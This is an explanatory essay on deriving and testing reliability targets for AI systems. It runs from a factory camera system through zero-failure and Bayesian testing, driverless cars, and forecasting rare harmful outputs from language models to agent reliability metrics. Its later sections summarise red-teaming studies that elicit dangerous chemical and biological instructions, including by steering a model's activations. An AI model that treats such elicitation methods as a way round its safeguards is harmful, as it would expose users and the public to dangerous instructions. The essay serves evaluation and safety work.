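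Limits also have to become stricter as the possible harm grows. A refinery operator who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death on site would not accept the same chance of poisoning nearby cities. Compton, a physicist working on the atomic bomb during the war, decided he would leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. Even that limit allowed an expected 7,000 deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, without counting anyone who would never have been born.

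Some rules go beyond a number. The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### From a system target to a component target

The factory's owners decide to tolerate one injury from the robot arm every 100,000 years. This limit is ten times stricter than the refinery figure, and it counts injuries as well as deaths. It is less extreme than it sounds, because the arm is one hazard among many. A factory with 100 machines that each just met this limit would expect one injury every 1,000 years.

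The target for the camera system follows in five steps.

1. With 5,000 approaches a year and one injury for every ten missed stops, the expected number of injuries a year is 500p.
2. One injury in 100,000 years is 0.00001 injuries a year.
3. If the camera system is the sole barrier, 500p must not exceed 0.00001. Dividing by 500 gives p = 0.00000002, or 2 misses in 100 million approaches.
4. The owners now consider adding a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the arm when someone breaks one. It fails once in 1,000 demands. The arm keeps moving only if both barriers fail, so the expected number of injuries a year becomes 500 × p × 1/1,000 = 0.5p.
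5. Setting 0.5p equal to 0.00001 gives p = 0.00002, or 2 misses in 100,000 approaches.

The fourth step assumes that the curtain is no more likely to fail when the camera system misses someone than at other times. The camera system misses someone about once in ten years, the curtain fails on one such occasion in 1,000, and one missed stop in ten injures someone. If the assumption holds, multiplying these three rates gives one injury in 100,000 years.

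The curtain raises the camera system's acceptable failure rate by a factor of 1,000, to 2 missed approaches in 100,000. Engineers can at least discuss that target seriously, although a network that misses 3 approaches in 100 is still hopeless. It is 1,500 times too unreliable with the curtain in place, and would be 1.5 million times too unreliable as the sole barrier.

People approach the arm about 1.25 times an hour, so the hourly column of the SIL table applies to these targets. As the sole barrier, the camera system may have 2.5 dangerous failures in 100 million hours, which is in the SIL 3 band. With the curtain, it may have 2.5 in 100,000 hours, which is more than even SIL 1 allows. It is easy to use the low-demand column by mistake, which would make the sole-barrier target of 2 in 100 million appear far beyond SIL 4.

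The FAA describes the same trade-off for a catastrophe that requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, the other component can be allowed to fail once in a million flight hours, which makes the chance of catastrophe one in a billion per flight hour. If the other component fails ten times as often, the chance of the hidden failure has to fall to 1 in 10,000 to keep the overall rate the same.

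The factory could use a person with a stop button instead of a curtain. If that person failed to act 1 time in 10, which is HSE's typical figure, the camera system's target would be 2 misses in 10 million. But the person would have only 1.25 seconds to notice a miss and react, so even 1 in 10 looks optimistic. Regulators disagree about whether to use such figures. HSE publishes them, but the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the errors of flight or maintenance crews. It asks whether people will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time.

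The figure of 2 in 100,000 covers the camera, network, controller and brakes together, so engineers have to divide it further among them. To do this, Dong and colleagues ask how each function could depart from what its designers intended, for instance by doing too much, too little or nothing. They trace each departure from its causes to its consequences, then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. Small probabilities add up when any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, and probabilities multiply when several independent failures have to occur together. If the camera, controller and brakes together fail on one approach in 100,000, the network can be allowed to miss only one in 100,000.

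Engineers can work up the tree to predict the accident rate, or down it to set a target failure rate for each component. Setting the targets often takes several rounds. If the network misses its target, the developers can retrain it, or the engineers can improve another component and allow the network a higher failure rate. The engineers should also vary the guesses, such as the one-in-ten chance of injury, to see how much the targets change.

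### Why accuracy is not a target

Developers often report a network's accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly. The factory cannot use accuracy as its target because a missed person and a false alarm lower it equally. If one image in 1,000 contains a person, a network that always outputs "nobody" is 99.9% accurate even though it never stops the arm.

Accuracy on a collection of test images also depends on which images the testers chose. Dong and colleagues instead define a classifier's probability of failure by how often each input occurs in use. For a finite set of possible inputs, it is

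λ = Σ I(x) × Op(x),

where the sum runs over every possible input x. I(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input. Op is called the operational profile.

Suppose the factory's network misses one in 1,000 people who crouch and one in a million who walk upright. If 1% of approaches are by people crouching, the network misses about 1.1 approaches in 100,000, which meets the target of 2 in 100,000. If a new task on the floor raises that share to 5%, the network misses about 5.1 in 100,000 and no longer meets the target, even though it would get the same score on the same test images.

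Engineers don't normally give software a failure probability, and the formula also helps with this problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid such probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process instead. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image, so it does not fail at random as a worn part does. But the images it gets wrong arrive with a certain frequency, so its wrong answers do too. Pai argues that this justifies treating poor performance as a failure with a probability.

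Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to derive a requirement for a network from a safety target. The example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft, taxiing at an airport, approaches a No Entry sign. Pilots also watch for signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure in the safety assessment, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. After engineers divide this limit among the parts of the system and adjust for an average of two signs per flight, the sign detector is allowed to fail up to 2 times in 10,000 taxi operations.

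The detector gets 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the network finds the sign in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability q, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when q is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1. At that value, the formula gives a failure rate of about 5 in 100,000, four times better than necessary.

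A system's success rate alone does not show whether it is adequate. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could be good enough for this warning system. In the factory, a camera system that stopped the arm on 99.99% of approaches would miss people five times as often as is acceptable, even with the light curtain.

Pai's calculation is weakest in assuming that the network's misses are independent from one image to the next. As with the factory camera, successive images look alike, so misses tend to cluster. Pai acknowledges this but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, provided that engineers don't also use it to check whether the system meets them. This condition is essential because a network that detected nine out of ten signs in every image, but never detected the tenth, would satisfy the requirement of 0.1 per image. The detector would then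 miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times its allowance. Engineers therefore have to test it on whole sequences of images, just as the factory has to count missed approaches instead of missed frames. Pai also leaves out false alarms and other objects that the network could mistake for a sign, and says that the resulting requirements are more optimistic than they should be.

### Harms with no agreed number

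The factory's calculation depends on a count of approaches, an estimate of how often a miss injures someone, and a limit the owners accept. For many harms from general-purpose AI, there is no agreement on any of these. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare many small harms, such as distress among people who use chatbots, with pollution and injuries from a chemical plant that an AI controls. They regard the comparison as a value judgment.

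The disagreement is greatest over catastrophe. The MIRI essay takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome of advanced AI. For its probability, the essay uses the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. Even 5% is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is loose, as the author acknowledges, because the survey figure covers the whole field and the essay does not weigh the possible benefits. But a risk 1,000 times lower than 5% would still be about 17 times Compton's limit.

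As of December 2025, the author knew of no major AI developer that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. These companies say their safety plans reduce risk to an acceptable level, so the author thinks it is reasonable to insist that they state what risk remains and why they are so sure.

An obvious objection is that any such number would be invented, and the essay contains much of the case for this. Industrial engineers usually have years or decades of accident data and detailed models of how their equipment works, whereas AI developers have benchmarks. There have been no superintelligent machines whose failures could be counted. The author admits that traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans, and offers only a very rough guess at how much an international ban or more alignment research would help. Compton was in a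 better position because physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite.

The reply is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but not to publish nothing. The author does not need an exact number, only the right power of ten and the reasons for it. A developer that goes ahead accepts some risk whether or not it writes an estimate down, and a written estimate gives outsiders assumptions they can challenge. However, people may treat an unsupported figure as evidence. If a company announced a risk of one in a million and nobody could check it, the announcement might reassure people more than it should. Such an estimate can inform a debate, but it cannot show that a system meets an acceptance criterion. If a developer cannot tell whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million, that matters in itself, because mature industries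 do not start operations whose safety they cannot establish with the required confidence.

Engineers can also set a requirement without estimating a probability for every event. In the nuclear industry, they define the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might crash into the reactor building. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a similar approach could make AI safety work more systematic. People would still have to judge which events are credible, and Bloomfield and Rushby caution that listing enough of them may be difficult for AI because the events can differ in so many ways.

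## How much failure-free testing is needed

With the light curtain in place, the factory's camera system is allowed to miss up to 2 approaches in 100,000. The most direct way to check this is to have people walk up to the arm many times and count the misses. If the system is good enough, the testers will see very few misses, perhaps none, so the owners need to know how much they can conclude from a test with no misses.

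### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the system misses each approach with probability p, whatever happened on the others. It stops the arm on one approach with probability 1 − p, and on n approaches in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a poor system can pass a short test by luck. The failure rate at which a system still has a 5% chance of passing satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Testers who see no failure in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 approaches without a miss support a claim of fewer than one miss in 100, and 3,000 support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000.

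The 95% is easy to misread as the probability that this particular system is good. If a factory tested only bad systems, every system that passed would still be bad.

With the curtain, the camera system needs 3/0.00002, or 150,000, clean approaches. Without it, the system may miss only 2 approaches in 100 million, so the factory would need 150 million clean approaches. Workers approach the arm 5,000 times a year, so ordinary use would take 30 years to produce 150,000 approaches and 30,000 years to produce 150 million. Testers staging one approach a minute, day and night, could finish 150,000 in about 15 weeks, but 150 million would take them 285 years, so the curtain makes the target practical to check as well as easier to meet.

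A zero-failure test can reject systems that are more reliable than required. A camera system that misses one approach in 100,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 150,000 approaches without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate about 28 times lower than the allowed rate.

### What one failure costs

If the testers see one miss, they have to count the ways in which a bad system could have produced either no misses or one. The bound now comes from

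(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

which gives p of about 4.7/n. The factory would need about 237,000 approaches with a single miss to support the claim that 150,000 clean ones support. With two misses the bound is 6.3/n, and the number rises to 315,000.

The owners should choose between these tests before they start. Suppose they plan for 150,000 clean approaches, see one miss, and then decide to continue to 237,000. A system right at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Planning for the longer test from the start keeps that chance at 5%, and a good system is more likely to pass the longer test than the shorter one. A camera system about nine times better than its target would pass the longer test 90% of the time.

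None of these tests allows the supplier to retrain the network after a miss and keep the earlier approaches in the count.

### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

The FAA's limit for failures that would destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing that one system meets this limit takes three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Two papers from 1993 established that no choice of statistical method avoids this difficulty.

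Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for t₀ hours. They found that the chance of it running for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, we must already have observed a billion.

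Such targets are reasonable, even though they may be impossible to test. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but often not enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one copy fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and such equipment usually costs too much to test more than ten. Testers would also learn very little about the failure rate from a single failure.

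Running tests faster is more promising, at least for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to the same target would take if a computer could run each test in a tenth of a second. Flight controls process ten inputs a second in service, so testing them would still take over a million years. Testing would take about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives one a month.

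The factory's network is slow in this sense. At ten recorded approaches a second, it could process 150 million in about six months, although this would test only the network and not the brakes. Someone would have to collect 150 million different approaches, because showing the same network the same images again provides no new evidence. They would also have to check the answers, which often takes much longer than running the program.

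Developers can instead fix each fault as it appears and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. They extrapolated that it would need 23 fixes to reach the target and that finding the last fault would take 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

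A good development process also provides some evidence, but not much. If a company's last n products all met their targets, and nobody knew anything else about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will do so at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%. Combining this record with a failure-free test strengthens the evidence, but not by the several powers of ten still needed.

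According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Matching human drivers

Driverless cars have a much looser target than flight controls, because human drivers kill people fairly often. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure rule to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It finds that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

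Lower confidence shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. But a car slightly more dangerous than a human driver would then have nearly an even chance of passing.

Less serious events are easier to measure because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. Real cars will be involved in some injuries, so they would need more miles than this.

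Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The safer the cars, the longer it takes, because deaths become rarer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars cannot prove safety by test-driving before release and need other kinds of evidence. Cars that already carry passengers can accumulate the miles needed, but people on the road bear the risk in the meantime.

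### Starting from a cautious belief

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include this knowledge by describing her beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updating it with the test results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail, so she has to make some of it up. When tests produce no failures, the made-up details can determine the conclusion.

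Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to driverless cars, and it works the same way for the factory.

1. The assessor states a limited belief that she can defend. She might be 90% sure that the camera system misses no more than 2 approaches in 10 million, which is 100 times better than the target.
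2. She considers every prior that fits this belief. The remaining 10% could lie on terrible systems, which a test would soon expose, or on systems only slightly worse than the target, which could survive a long test.
3. She chooses the prior that will leave her least confident after the test. For a clean record, this puts 90% on a system that only just meets the stricter goal and 10% on one that only just misses the target.
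4. She updates this prior with the results. If θ is her initial confidence, ε the stricter goal and p the target, her confidence after n clean trials is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Each further clean approach is slightly more likely if the system is good than if it is bad, so her confidence rises. Here 95% does mean that she is 95% sure the claim is true. How many clean approaches she needs to get there depends heavily on how confident she was at the start.

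| Initial confidence that the system meets the stricter goal | Clean approaches needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 260,000 |
| 50% | 149,000 |
| 90% | 38,000 |
| 95% | None |

The zero-failure rule requires 150,000, so a strong initial belief shortens the test by about three quarters and a weak one lengthens it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road testing. With 90% initial confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, the required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million, while with 10% confidence it rose to 476 million.

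The last row of the table shows the weakness of the method. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no further testing, so the result depends entirely on whether her initial belief was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, or on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that engineers can verify by conventional means. Such a record is hard to get. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the factory would need eight earlier camera systems that all met the stricter goal to justify even 90% confidence. Showing that just one of them misses no more than 2 approaches in 10 million would take 15 million approaches without a miss. The simple subsystem is a much more believable source of confidence because engineers can check it thoroughly.

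The stricter goal also has to be well below the target. If it were only 10% lower, the assessor with 90% initial confidence would need about 374,000 failure-free approaches. No amount of failure-free operation will support a claim stricter than the goal, because she has stated no confidence that the system does better than the goal.

Failures greatly increase the amount of testing this method requires. Suppose the assessor also assumes that no camera system could do better than one miss in a billion. After a single miss, the number of approaches required rises from 38,000 to about 530,000, more than twice the 237,000 that the classical calculation requires. This is because, after a miss, the worst prior is one under which a good system would almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence that the system is bad. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 43 deaths in which the conservative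 method requires 79 billion miles and the classical one about 5 billion.

### When caution backfires

Assessors who try to be cautious can still be too optimistic, because the worst prior for estimating the average failure rate differs from the worst prior for deciding whether the rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces unjustified confidence.

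In the factory the mistake could be serious. After 10,000 clean approaches, the prior that is worst for the average failure rate gives the bad system a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000. A system that bad would probably have missed at least once by then, so the assessor's confidence rises to 96% and she approves. The correct prior gives the bad system a miss rate just above 2 in 100,000, and such a system would usually complete 10,000 approaches without a miss. Her confidence should therefore be only 92%, and she should continue testing until she reaches 38,000 clean approaches.

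Incomplete records can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines logs that record when a classifier failed but not how. Its example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and the claim is an upper limit on the combined rate of these errors.

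Taking the type of failure into account makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails, but it can greatly increase the testing needed after one failure. In one scenario, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure then needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who takes the types into account, and believes that neither type can be rarer than some minimum, needs about 1,000 times as many. The ratio matters more than the totals because nobody will run a test of that length.

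If the second assessor believes only that the total error rate cannot fall below some minimum, she can never regain her confidence after the monitor misses a danger. Her belief allows for a good monitor that rarely raises a false alarm and never misses a danger. A miss rules out that possibility and leaves only bad monitors. To avoid this, she has to make the odd argument that even a good monitor would sometimes make each kind of error.

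This is an extreme worst case, and Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative. But operators can easily avoid the problem by recording the type of every failure. If old logs don't include the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. The factory should at least record whether each failure was a missed person or a stop triggered by a coat.

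### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The methods so far treat each trial as a success or a failure. Testers can measure language models more finely, because they can put the same query to a model many times and get different answers. A query that gets a safe answer once may have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one, and testers can try to measure that chance before anything goes wrong.

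Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such measurements to predict what a model would do on far more queries than they had tested. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Every elicitation probability in a small test may be tiny, but a larger set of queries will usually include higher ones. They found that each time the number of queries increases tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability moves closer to zero by about the same proportion.

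Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, even though nobody has yet seen a dangerous answer. To make a real forecast, Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest probabilities in the test so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit the line and extend it.

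The method was tested on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

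Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are a weak basis for approving a system. They also come without a confidence level, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work, so a developer could not use them to meet a criterion like the factory's. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment that looked for useful instructions in any wording also gave accurate forecasts.

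The method works only if the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request breaks that condition. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale, but nobody has checked.

Measuring each elicitation probability by repetition also takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

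They used importance sampling to find such rare answers with less work. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. However, small changes in the wording of a request could shift the probability by several powers of ten. A precise estimate for one request therefore doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond to the next, and Angell and colleagues also had to extrapolate from many requests to unseen ones.

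*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use stop giving useful estimates once a behaviour is rare enough. It presents a method for provoking and estimating one rare behaviour, severe overuse of computing resources, and tests it on 12 models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling works by causing many failures, which may be dangerous when the system under test can act in the world. It proposes training agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst case. This would make testing easier, but the predicted failures could still be unacceptable.

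### What every number assumes

The rule of 3/n assumes that trials are independent, conditions are realistic, scoring is correct and the system does not change. The more advanced methods relax some of these assumptions but do not remove them, and a test with no failures may not reveal that one of them is violated.

Trials are not independent if testers keep repeating the same walk in the same clothes. Suppose approaches come in batches of ten so alike that the network gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The 150,000 approaches then count as only 15,000 independent ones, and the bound becomes 2 misses in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Clusters of misses usually reveal this problem, but a test without misses has no clusters, so the engineers have to check how varied the approaches were. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence,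 her worst-case confidence first rises as the number of trials without a miss grows, then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run without misses may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

The trials also have to follow the operational profile, the mix of inputs that Dong and colleagues use to define a classifier's failure rate. If 1% of the 150,000 test approaches are by people crouching, the clean record includes only 1,500 of them and supports a bound of just one miss in 500 for that group. The record provides no evidence about conditions that the testers left out. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weight it by how often the situation occurs. For a network that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, these estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate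 had hidden. Misses concentrated in one situation, or records of real use with a different mix from the test, are signs that the trials did not follow the profile.

Scoring errors weaken the bound. If reviewers notice only a share s of the failures, a clean record supports a bound of 3/(sn). If they overlooked half the misses, the bound would rise from 2 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. The factory can check for overlooked misses by having two people score the same recordings, or by adding a few known misses to see whether the reviewers find them. Scoring is harder when a driverless car brakes, because the braking changes what happens next, and someone has to work out whether there would have been a collision without it.

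Finally, the system has to stay the same. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing is needed after an update, assuming that the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. She needs about 19 million if she is 99% sure, and about 170 million if she is 80% sure. The last figure is far more than the old version needed, because she has no separate reason to believe that the new version meets the stricter goal.

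A history of successful updates does not show that the latest version is safe either. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's driverless cars. They consider the models' forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger. An update can also make a car worse even when the long-term trend is good, and the forecast will not reflect this until the next failure, which may come surprisingly early.

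## Measuring the reliability of language models and agents

Language models do thousands of jobs, unlike the factory's network, which has a single job that can be checked with a video recording. People also increasingly run language models as agents, programs in which a model completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. Developers usually report an agent's mean success rate, the share of test tasks it completes when it tries each one once, but somebody who has to rely on the agent needs to know more than that.

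Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of success on each run of any task, so it gets through eight runs of the same task without a failure only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A successful trial run is therefore only weak evidence about the next run. The second agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its users can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

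The first agent is better for some purposes. If a failure is easy to spot, as when a program won't start, users can try again, and at least one of two attempts will succeed 99% of the time. Trying again never helps with the second agent. The first agent loses this advantage when there is no time for a second attempt, as when a robot arm has 1.25 seconds to stop.

### Counting repeated successes

Two measures separate these agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

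pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Testers average each measure over all the tasks. With eight attempts, the first agent scores almost 100% on pass@k and 43% on pass^k, while the second scores 90% on both. A wide gap between the two measures means an agent can do a task but does not do it every time.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With five successes in six runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

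Tests of language models usually stop at k = 4 or k = 8, but safety can require a much larger k. The acceptable failure rate for the factory's camera system, with the light curtain in place, is 2 missed approaches in 100,000. At that rate, the system has a 90% chance of missing nobody in a year's 5,000 approaches, so the owners are in effect asking for a pass^5,000 of 90%.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

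Google DeepMind released a test of this kind, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions for experts. The new exam has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

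*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups its questions into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and could not run code.

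The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and earned credit for 92.4% of the families. The top five models averaged 85.8% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%, and the weakest model reached 18.6%. Almost none of the shortfall was due to lack of ability. When one success in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

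Astra's two scores also imply that its errors are concentrated in a small number of families. If it had a 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. This helps anyone relying on Astra, because concentrated errors are easier to find and avoid. But Astra also solved every family within four attempts, so a user who tried one of the troublesome questions once could easily see a correct answer and conclude that it was safe.

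Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace a specialised person detector with a general-purpose model.

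To build the exam, Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five older models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person. Because of this selection, the exam does not measure how often models get easy questions wrong in general, and the error rate on easy questions that people actually ask is probably lower.

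The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people tried each original question, and the team kept it if at least three of them got it right. Even on the questions that were kept, people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, seven points below Astra. Nobody asked them the same questions four times, so there is no human score for whole families. People may also make careless mistakes that they would catch on a second look.

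### Twelve metrics for agents

Answering correctly every time is only part of being dependable. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control. They found the same four concerns in each industry and designed twelve metrics to measure them in AI agents.

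| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether repeated runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much the cost, time and number of tool calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
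| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy when instructions have the same meaning but different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
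| Predictability | Brier score | The squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How serious the violations are when they happen |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency for T tasks is

(1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task t. If an agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, that task contributes 1, and if it succeeds half the time, the task contributes 0. With enough runs, the agent that has a 90% chance on every task scores 0.64, and the agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks scores 1. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

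To measure robustness, testers divide the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. This score doesn't show whether the agent solves the same tasks under both conditions. If an agent solved one half of the tasks with the original wording and only the other half with new wording, it would still score a perfect 1.

The Brier score is

1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

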